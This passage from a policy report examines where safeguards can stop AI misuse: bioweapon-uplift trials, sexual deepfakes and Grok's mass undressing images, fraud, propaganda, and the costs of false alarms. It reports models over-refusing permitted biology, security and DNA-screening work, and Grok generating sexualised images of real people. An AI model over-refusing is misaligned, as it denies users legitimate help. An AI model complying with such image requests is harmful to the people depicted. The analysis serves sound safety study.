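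If such groups struggled, a lone beginner with a chatbot seems unlikely to succeed. But this history is limited evidence. States wanted weapons they could produce in quantity and store, which may require more than a single attack does. Secrecy and poor management also held some state programmes back, and a small group may have less trouble with either. None of these people had an adviser who could answer questions at any hour.

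Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure in the right order, or to recognise a common failure, would take weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure would take years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but doubt that every route to serious harm requires it.

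Jia and colleagues cite the roughly 131,500 biology and biomedical degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the thousands of students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year, as evidence that the basic skills are common. But most of those students had teachers, and an attacker might not. The laboratory trial is better evidence of what people can do without a teacher. Its organisers had expected one core task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55.3% of the internet-only group completed it without one.

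The newer reply to the historical argument is that a model can act as the mentor. A person can describe a failed experiment or upload a photograph of it, and the model can suggest what went wrong. The evidence for this is still limited. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, and those who uploaded more did no better on the one task the researchers could analyse. The September tests of Mythos 5.1 point to another difficulty, since a beginner is least able to tell when the model is wrong.

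The two sides of this dispute therefore have different skills in mind. Practice seems to be enough to learn much of the hands-on lab work, so inexperience alone is a weak defence and suppliers' control of materials matters more. Expert judgement is still scarce, but models are improving at parts of it, which strengthens the case for restricting the help they give unknown users.

### Scientists whom Anthropic blocked

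Trials with volunteers don't show who actually seeks this kind of help. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder counts five cases and notes that the law did not require Anthropic to act.

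Research that could support a weapon can also have a peaceful purpose, so the five cases do not show that anyone intended harm. Anthropic can report only what it notices on its own service.

The cases matter because these users were scientists, while most of the debate and the largest trials concern beginners. A scientist already has bench skills and may have a laboratory, so missing knowledge could be more of what stops them. Scientists can also recognise a model's mistakes. Suppliers' checks are weak against a trusted scientist, so the company that runs the model may be better placed to notice a worrying pattern. With a beginner, the supplier is more likely to be better placed, because an order from someone with no laboratory should look suspicious.

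### A trial that could settle more of it

Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would do the most to narrow the disagreement. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, the standard formula implies that the trial would need about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as in 2025, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Choosing tasks that more beginners can finish, or allowing more time, would reduce the number of people needed.

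A study with three groups would be more informative than one with two. The first group would use a model without safeguards, the second would use the same model as released to the public, and the third would use only the internet. Comparing the first and third groups would measure uplift, and comparing the first and second would show how much of that uplift the safeguards remove. Including trained biologists as well as beginners would test whether the results from the five scientists are a better guide to the danger than those from the 153 novices.

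Such a trial would still not test whether volunteers could obtain dangerous materials, since organisers cannot ethically let them try. Organisers could test this separately by having volunteers order harmless substitutes from suppliers who have agreed to take part. If many volunteers succeeded, the case for spending on suppliers' checks would be stronger, regardless of the size of the uplift.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift in laboratory skill with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They apparently expect other obstacles to keep the risk from rising as much as the skill. If the forecast is right and AI models cause the whole increase, perfect safeguards on every model would halve the risk, and suppliers, laboratories and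 health services would have to deal with the rest.

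## Which stage can stop harmful images, fraud and propaganda

After a model has answered, suppliers can still stop someone who wants to make a pathogen, but a person who wants a sexual image of a classmate needs only a photograph of her and a model that will comply. Later safeguards have more chances to stop fraud and propaganda, because the messages still have to reach people and fraudsters also have to collect the money.

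Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) states that nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported since 2023 that students used AI to make sexual images of classmates.

### Two image generators from 2022

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators released in 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in April and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion in August. OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data, offered the model only through its own service, required users to register, and filtered both prompts and generated images. Stability AI trained its model on LAION-5B, a barely filtered collection of links to billions of captioned web images, and published the weights. It included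 a classifier to block sexual images, but people who downloaded the model could remove the classifier.

Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Modified versions of Stable Diffusion became standard tools for making such images. The comparison supports early safeguards in general, but it doesn't show how much the data filtering contributed, because OpenAI used many safeguards at once.

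An older case isolates the effect of training data better. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) mentions an early study of DeepNude, a 2019 app for undressing people in photographs. The app could not produce images of men because its developers had trained it only on images of women.

In November 2022, Stability AI filtered most sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the model drew bodies badly. About two weeks later, the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Anyone who wanted sexual images could still use version 1, because nobody could withdraw its weights.

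Kamachee and colleagues see the same pattern in video. In late 2025, models from one open-weight family, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, had produced about 94% of the sexual videos they could attribute on Civitai, a site for sharing models and their output. Wan models had also produced about 91% of the other videos, so the first figure mostly reflects Wan's popularity. Searches of Reddit forums provide stronger evidence, because Wan accounted for 40% of the model mentions on sexual forums and 16% on ordinary ones.

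### Abuse images in the training data

In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that LAION-5B contained more than 3,000 entries that he suspected led to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the dataset's publishers then withdrew it.

Thiel relied largely on hash matching. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel changes the whole code, so services that look for abuse images also use "perceptual" hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Analysts confirm that an image is illegal and add its hash to a shared list. A platform then compares each upload with the list:

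Distance = number of positions at which the two hashes differ

If the distance between an upload's hash and a known image's hash is below a chosen threshold, the platform treats the upload as a copy. Raising the threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures. Platforms can make this comparison without storing any illegal images.

The dataset's publishers used the same method to clean it. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that they checked it against more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and web addresses. They removed 2,236 links and released the remaining roughly 5.5 billion image-caption pairs as Re-LAION-5B.

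Hash matching finds only images that someone has already identified and added to a list. A newly generated image isn't on the list, so a service can catch its first upload only with a classifier, which makes more mistakes. Once an analyst has added the image, hash matching can stop further copies.

Later dataset builders have combined both methods. *MONET* (2026) used a vetted version of Re-LAION, which excluded 1.29 million images, then ran three classifiers and discarded another 1.19 million images that at least one had flagged. Together, the two steps removed only 2.1% of the collection. *MONET* then inspected the 100 images most similar to a few known sexual ones and found nothing more, but this was a very small check for a collection of 118.6 million.

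Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on the old version. Even a model trained on the cleaned version can combine things it learned separately. If it has learned adult nudity and what children look like, it may produce an abuse image without having seen one, and Ding and colleagues cite research in which models did so after filtering. This kind of output is more like the propensities that O'Brien and colleagues found hard to filter than like a rare laboratory method. Stability AI tried to go further by removing all sexual images, but users can fine-tune an open-weight model to restore its ability to generate them.

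### What the reporting centres count

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and has them removed, found 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The foundation reported this as a 26,362% rise. The percentage is so large because the 2024 count was so small, but the increase is still serious.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US reporting centre, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Those totals include forms of exploitation other than abuse images, such as instructions for grooming. For 2025, Medeiros and colleagues give a figure of more than 30,000 reports about users who tried to generate abuse images by entering prompts or uploading pictures. Because this figure is narrower than the earlier totals, it does not show that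 reports fell.

All these numbers also depend on how hard companies look. The 30,000 reports show that an operator can notice people attempting this and report them, but there is no operator to do so when someone runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

### Grok in January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and can screen the requests users send it. xAI also owns the social network X, which Grok is built into, so the company could have acted both when users made an image and when they spread it.

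In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's public account on X to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

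Other counts are broadly consistent. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites a researcher's figure of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day, which at that rate would be about 1.4 million in nine days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of a sample of more than 20,000 images.

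The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that there were just over three million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. It based the estimate for children on 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. It also counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the count does not support that description.

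On January 8, X limited image generation on the network to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. The following week it said Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the platform.

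Governments also put pressure on the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal case on January 12. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new measures but kept the case open. The threat of penalties may well have hastened those measures, but the formal process has been much slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in mid-October, with its scope narrowed to illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, it can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site.

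British law was much weaker on making illegal images, the most important stage, than on sharing them. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images because the Online Safety Act did not cover that form of generation.

Requiring a platform to assess its own risks does little good if it can leave a product out of the assessment. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission's investigation was unresolved in early December.

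Techdirt notes that police have also arrested several people for using Grok to make abuse images, in some cases after X reported them. Such arrests may deter others, but they depend on an operator that keeps records and checks them.

### Services built to undress people

xAI had a large business to protect, whereas many smaller services exist only to undress people. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 such "nudifier" services. They depend on ordinary companies for hosting, search results and card payments, and Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found more than 100 in Apple's and Google's app stores.

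Closing these services should most hinder people with little technical skill. Medeiros and colleagues studied 282,154 comments from a 4chan community that made sexual images of real people, mainly celebrities. Only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image received one in reply, though the study's automated labels may have missed some replies. People who can't make such images themselves evidently can't count on volunteers and may turn to a commercial app.

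Nudifier apps gain users through referrals. On six Reddit forums, about two-thirds of the posts that mentioned one of these apps contained a referral link, which typically earned the poster free credits. In October 2025, the most-promoted app changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, although some users moved to rivals. This is one case, and the company may have acted for its own commercial reasons, but it suggests that removing the reward can reduce the advertising.

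The effects of action against hosts are less certain. Civitai removed models that imitate real people in May 2025. Mentions of tools and files in the 4chan community rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues interpret this rise as possible displacement. Members said they were making replacements and sharing them privately.

A stronger test came that spring. On April 28, 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a leading site for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider withdrew. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened on three other sites. For each site's deepfake section, they combined other pornographic sections into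 a weighted average that had followed a similar trend beforehand, and used it to estimate what would have happened without the two events:

Effect in a given week = posts in the deepfake section − weighted average of posts in the comparison sections

| Section | Average extra posts a week | Average extra newly active contributors a week |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |
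| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Not measurable, as users are anonymous |

Activity rose on all three sites. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board, 86.1% were requests for sexual fakes, mostly of private individuals. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity elsewhere without reducing it.

The evidence that deepfake posting did not fall is stronger than the evidence that it moved to other sites. MrDeepfakes had collected about 49,000 posts in seven years, an average of roughly 134 a week, so its former users probably explain only part of the growth. Better AI tools would also have increased posting in the deepfake sections but not in the others, with or without a new law. On Site A, the rise began in March, before either event. The data end in September 2025, before the Act required platforms to remove anything.

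Payment firms have less power over AI misuse than they had over spam in 2010, when nearly all spammers depended on a few banks. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after its card processor withdrew, and people who run open-weight models themselves may not need to pay anyone.

### Removing images and banning tools

Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month, urging them to comply. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (September 2026) tells victims how to complain about a platform that misses the deadline. The letters are evidence that the regulator is paying attention, but not of how often platforms remove images on time.

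The duty gives victims a remedy many of them lacked, but it starts only after they have found and reported the image. Other users can copy a picture many times in 48 hours. At the rate measured in January, Grok would have posted more than 320,000 sexualised images in that time. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, which hash matching is well suited to finding. The short deadline may lead platforms to remove lawful images.

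Medeiros and colleagues point out that the Act covers the people who publish images and the platforms that host them, but not those who build the tools, advertise them or teach others to use them. 4chan users who discussed the law mostly dismissed it, though that was before the removal duty began.

Britain is requiring platforms to act before a victim complains. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) told companies that within weeks they must have safeguards against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes.

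The EU has gone further and banned nudification tools. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, the ban covers selling an AI system intended for nudification, selling an AI system that lacks reasonable safeguards against it, and using a system for that purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* adds that the ban also covers child sexual abuse material and that companies had until December 2, 2026, to comply. The rule on safeguards matters most because it applies to general-purpose products such as Grok as well as apps advertised for undressing people.

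Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reports that officials had not settled how national authorities and the EU's AI Office would divide enforcement. The AI Act also exempts people who use a system for purely personal purposes, so making images at home is a matter for criminal law. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best approach when the EU has not yet vigorously enforced its existing ones.

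Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and in July xAI sued to block it. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who does not defend these apps, considers the law far too broad and probably unconstitutional. A ban on tools is harder to draft than a removal law because it has to distinguish nudification tools from ordinary image editors, not just describe the prohibited images.

Safeguards in the service have the best record against sexual images. DALL-E 2 seems to have avoided large-scale abuse of this kind, and X greatly reduced the number of public images within days of deciding to act. These safeguards work mainly against casual users, who are numerous. People with more skill moved to open-weight models and private channels, where the main remaining safeguard is filtering the training data, which they can easily avoid by using older, unfiltered models.

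### Fraud and the path of the money

A fraudster can ask a model for a message that looks innocent, so neither filtering nor refusal training helps much. But other companies can intervene at each step of a typical scam, which OpenAI's 2025 threat reports divide into making contact, building enthusiasm or fear, and taking the money.

A scam centre in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write opening messages with a link to a WhatsApp chat. The scammers then moved people to Telegram, paid them small sums for liking TikTok videos, and finally asked them to deposit cryptocurrency. OpenAI and WhatsApp's owner, Meta, disrupted the operation together in 2025. OpenAI could see the scripts and WhatsApp could see the accounts, but neither could see the whole operation. WhatsApp also banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of that year, and it would be hard to intervene on that scale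 by examining prompts.

Banks stop a great deal of fraud, but less of the kind that AI helps most. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, reported that in 2024 banks prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment. That was 67p of every pound that criminals tried to take this way. Persuasive messages and cloned voices are more useful for getting victims to send the money themselves, and British victims lost another £451 million that way. Banks find these payments harder to recognise because the real customer is making them, often after being told to ignore warnings.

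In early 2024, criminals used AI-generated copies of colleagues on a video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. Calling back on a known number, or requiring approval from a second person who had not been on the call, might have stopped the transfers whatever software the criminals used.

About 70% of British fraud cases in which victims sent the money themselves began online, so platforms could often act before banks, but they have less financial reason to. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most of these victims, up to £85,000 each, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. Social networks have no such duty, and some earn money from fraudulent advertisements. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned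 goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too inclusive.

None of these totals separates fraud that involved AI from fraud that did not. They show where companies can stop fraud in general, and most of the checks companies use work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message. Models can also help potential victims. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them.

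### Propaganda and the search for an audience

A propagandist needs accounts and readers, but no payment. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including influence operations, scams and hacking. In its first detailed report on influence operations, in May 2024, it rated five of them on a six-point scale of impact. None scored above 2, meaning they posted on several platforms without reaching many real communities. In one 2025 case, an operation probably based in China used ChatGPT to write both posts and the replies to them, so that its accounts appeared to have an audience.

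Anthropic described a more elaborate operation that year. A commercial service used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts for its clients, including deciding what each account should write and when it should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

Banning a user from one model does not necessarily stop a campaign. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The refusal did little to hinder the operation, but OpenAI could share evidence of the wider campaign from the account's history.

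These accounts come from developers, who choose which cases to publish, can find only the operations that use their services, and have an interest in reporting that they caught an operation early. Campaigns that run entirely on open-weight models will not appear in these reports, and they may be larger or more skilful than those that do.

The small audiences are also weak evidence that any particular safeguard works. Most of these operations had already posted their material by the time a developer found them, and they attracted few readers anyway. Social networks can limit them further by removing groups of linked accounts, which works whether a person or a model wrote the posts. But much of the protection so far may come from how hard it is to get strangers' attention, and a propagandist who already controls a popular account or a television channel doesn't have that problem.

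## What each stage costs legitimate users

When a social network removes a propagandist's accounts, it may also remove some that belong to real people with unpopular views. Safeguards at every stage result in similar mistakes, but these affect different users depending on the stage, and some users have a much better chance of getting the mistake corrected.

A data filter affects everyone who uses the model. If the developer removed toxicology from the training data, a nurse who asks about an overdose gets a poor answer and may not realise that a filter is the reason. She can't appeal, because no employee can restore the knowledge for her. One advantage for her is that the filter doesn't require anyone to read her questions.

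A refusal affects one person, who sees it happen and can rephrase the question or try another service. If a DNA supplier holds up an order, the customer can send a biosafety approval. If a platform removes a post, its author can usually appeal, but the intended audience may have lost interest by the time the appeal succeeds.

### Why most alarms are false

The first generation of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* flagged 0.38% of real traffic, and the second flagged 0.05%. At those rates, if each system screened a million harmless exchanges and caught one real attempt at misuse, the first would also flag about 3,800 harmless exchanges and the second about 500.

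| Share of harmless exchanges flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flag is real | Review time at five minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 1 in 3,801 | 317 hours |
| 0.05% | 500 | 1 in 501 | 42 hours |

The general formula is

Share of flags that are real = *p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of exchanges that are real attempts, *d* is the share of those that the system catches, and *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Better detection hardly helps here, because *d* is already close to 1 and can't go higher. For half of the flags to be real, *f* would have to fall to one in a million, 500 times lower than the better of the two rates.

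The result depends heavily on the assumption of one attempt per million. If one exchange in a thousand were a real attempt, as might happen on an image generator popular with people who want to make fake nudes of classmates, a system that caught 90% of attempts and flagged 0.05% of harmless exchanges would be right about 64% of the exchanges it flagged.

Automatic blocking can still make sense when most flags are false, if each block does little damage. Losing one answer, or getting it from a weaker model, is a nuisance. But closing an account or calling the police over a single flag would be indefensible, because in the first example it would punish 500 innocent people for every guilty one.

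Human review can reduce such mistakes, but at these rates a reviewer who has dismissed 400 flags in a row may well dismiss the one that matters. The company's staff would also read hundreds of innocent people's conversations for each real attempt they found. Looking for repeated flags on one account narrows the search, but less than it would if the mistakes were independent. A virologist may set off the same classifier every day for the same innocent reason.

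The average false-alarm rate is also misleading when a small group of users receives most of the false alarms. If 1% of users worked in a sensitive field and received all the false alarms, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system wrongly flagged 5% of their exchanges. Other users would see no false alarms and might not understand the complaints.

The false alarm rate is partly the developer's choice. For some of its tests, Anthropic set the threshold so that its classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also inconvenience more legitimate users.

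### Biologists and security researchers

Researchers call needless refusal "over-refusal". A clear recent case is Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic expected many false positives but accepted them because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. Users in other fields therefore got the model sooner, while biologists had legitimate questions refused.

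The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026) reports that harmless requests triggered the safeguards while Anthropic was adjusting them, and that some sessions stopped mid-task. Even after the August update, one observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". That update mostly helped patients, students and clinicians. Professional biologists, who probably have the most to gain from a stronger model, still got the weaker one for much of their work.

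Security researchers have had a similar experience. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Fable 5.1 interrupts users less often, but Anthropic still redirects requests for penetration testing (where a client pays someone to try to break into its systems) to its less capable Opus models.

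The safeguards sometimes interrupt people who work in neither field. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 and 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, the safeguards intervened on some tasks, which the company scored as zero.

Stricter screening can also catch more misuse. In SecureBio's outside test, GPT-6 Astra refused more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but also more of the harmless ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many requests of each kind real users send, which the test could not measure.

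Over-refusal can even weaken other safeguards. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could help DNA suppliers check their customers. The study had to leave out several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because they often refused the work on biosecurity grounds.

In cybersecurity, a refusal can leave a third party exposed to attack. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 essay from the AI security testing company Irregular, argues that attackers and defenders use many of the same tools, so refusing to help defenders leaves systems less secure. It suggests alternatives to outright refusal, such as monitoring the user or asking for identification first. It also suggests considering how advanced the requested technique is. Undergraduate-level techniques are useful to many people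 and easy to find elsewhere, so blocking them does little good. Expert techniques interest fewer people, most of whom work for organisations that can vouch for them.

### Delays to DNA orders

A DNA supplier can correctly flag a sequence and still delay an innocent customer. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureDNA, a free automated screening system. The team ran it on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had already made for customers. SecureDNA would have denied 0.27% of them to a customer without special permission. Only 30 pieces, about one in 5,000 of those screened, were false alarms, meaning that the DNA came from an uncontrolled virus or a mutant missing from the public databases.

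At current order volumes, Baum and colleagues expect about four such mistakes a day worldwide, along with about 50 requests a day from legitimate laboratories that do need controlled DNA. The delay for those laboratories depends on how fast someone can confirm who they are.

Other estimates are much higher or much lower because they count different things. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024) states that suppliers' systems flag about 5% of orders and that reviewing one flag can take several hours. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) estimates that suppliers now wrongly reject under 0.001% of orders, but predicts that they will become more cautious once the law holds them responsible.

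| Measure | Share of orders or sequences |
|---|---|
| Orders flagged, *Practical Questions* | About 5% |
| Orders flagged under new rules, RAND Europe's forecast | 0.5–4% |
| Sequences denied without special permission, SecureDNA | 0.27% |
| Orders wrongly rejected under new rules, RAND Europe's forecast | 0.01–0.11% |
| False alarms, SecureDNA | 0.02% |
| Orders wrongly rejected today, RAND Europe | Under 0.001% |

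RAND Europe forecasts that new rules would delay between 500 and 4,000 of every 100,000 orders and wrongly stop 10 to 110. The forecast relies on the judgement of compliance staff at screening companies. RAND Europe also expects mandatory screening to reduce orders placed in the EU by 0.6%, because prices would rise and some research would move abroad.

It assumes that checking each flagged order costs €100, which it says is probably too high. Acelas and colleagues measured part of this work. A person took 15.6 minutes to research a customer, which cost about $14. When a language model collected the information and a person made the decision, the research took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18, with similar accuracy. The comparison leaves out correspondence with the customer, which may well cause most of the wait. In a small separate test, eight of the ten AI set-ups accepted part of a fabricated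 customer's story, so speeding up the check does not necessarily make it safer.

Seven organisations interviewed for *Screening State of Play* (2024) acknowledged passing on to customers at least part of the cost of screening or of handling import and export rules. Small suppliers have less profit to absorb these costs, so strict rules could favour large suppliers.

RAND Europe estimates that mandatory screening would still prevent €6 of losses for every €1 it cost. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British estimate of £3.50 for every £1. Both figures depend mainly on how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody knows. RAND Europe adapted its model from a British one, so the two estimates may not be independent. RAND Europe's model also doesn't fully count any long-term loss of innovation. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, helped fund RAND Europe's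 research.

### Posts that platforms remove by mistake

Content moderation produces mistakes on a far larger scale. In January 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. Even two million removals would mean 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day. Kaplan was announcing looser rules, so Meta had a reason to emphasise the errors.

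In 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its human reviewers at home, YouTube relied more on software to remove videos and deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little. Between April and June, it took down more than 11 million videos. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of these removals, but they won about half of their appeals, compared with a quarter in the previous three months.

Successful appeals are a poor measure of the error rate. People who know they broke the rules may not bother to appeal, which makes the success rate higher than the error rate. Many people with a good case also give up, so the number of successful appeals is lower than the number of mistakes.

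Wrongly flagging a photo as child abuse can harm a user much more than wrongly removing a post. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his small son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account, so he lost his email, phone service and years of photographs. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, and its appeal process did not give him access to anyone with the authority to correct the mistake.

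### Fewer restrictions for people who identify themselves

Verified access is meant to reduce false alarms by giving the company more information about the user. A question about exploiting a software flaw is more likely to be legitimate if it comes from a hospital's security team than from an anonymous new account. If the company has already verified the team, it can loosen the screen for them and keep it strict for unverified users.

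OpenAI launched its main programme for security work in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The article describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. In May the company released GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview.

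Individuals must show government identification and pass a "know your customer" check like a bank's. Since September 1, they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which makes a stolen password much less useful, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. People who don't comply keep ordinary access to ChatGPT. An approved organisation may not extend its access to outside customers or build it into a product for them, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

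Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Members of the life sciences programme can use Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic developed this programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. Only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 then, though the company was working with the government to admit others, including some abroad.

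SecureDNA's version relies on checks that laboratories already undergo. A researcher asks the institution's biosafety officer to approve a list of organisms or genes, and the officer signs a digital "exemption token". When the researcher orders DNA on that list, the screening system lets the order through and notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. The researcher proves their identity with an authentication app or a physical key that costs $20 to $30. The procedure would add little work for someone at a well-run university.

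Some legitimate users find it harder than others to prove that they are legitimate. Acelas and colleagues warn that checks based on public records take longer for early-career researchers, start-ups that keep a low profile, and institutions with little presence on the web. Scientists in poorer countries, who already have more trouble getting biological materials, may suffer most. A self-taught security researcher who reports flaws in their spare time has no employer to vouch for them.

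Without a shared list of approved customers, a new DNA buyer may have to prove the same facts to every supplier, and an AI user may have to do the same for every developer. US officials considered such a list for DNA in 2010. Epstein and colleagues explain that the government rejected it because suppliers would have had to share their customer lists and update them too often.

Verification also reduces users' privacy. Once a company has a passport on file, it can connect every sensitive question to a named person. A leak could reveal which laboratory is working on which vaccine, or which journalist is investigating a piece of spyware. Researchers whose governments distrust them have particular reason to worry. Legitimate users who want to stay anonymous must either identify themselves or accept a worse tool.

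Technical design can reduce this loss. SecureDNA scrambles each order before comparing it with the list of controlled sequences, so the company running the comparison learns little except whether there was a match. This works because the system only has to find known sequences. A developer checking for misuse of a language model usually has to understand the conversation, which is much harder to do without reading it.

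A credential also doesn't prove good intentions. The people Anthropic blocked in September over work that could support biological weapons were scientists, according to CBS News, and some scientists like them could presumably pass an identity check. So verified access still needs some monitoring, which makes the privacy objection harder to answer.

Removable knowledge modules would suit these programmes well, because the developer could switch on virology only for approved laboratories. The public version would contain little virology, so a jailbreak could extract less. The developer could then screen that version less strictly, and a student asking about cell division would be flagged less often. However, an unapproved virologist, like the user of a filtered model, could not get a good answer by rephrasing the question.

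### Small burdens and rare catastrophes

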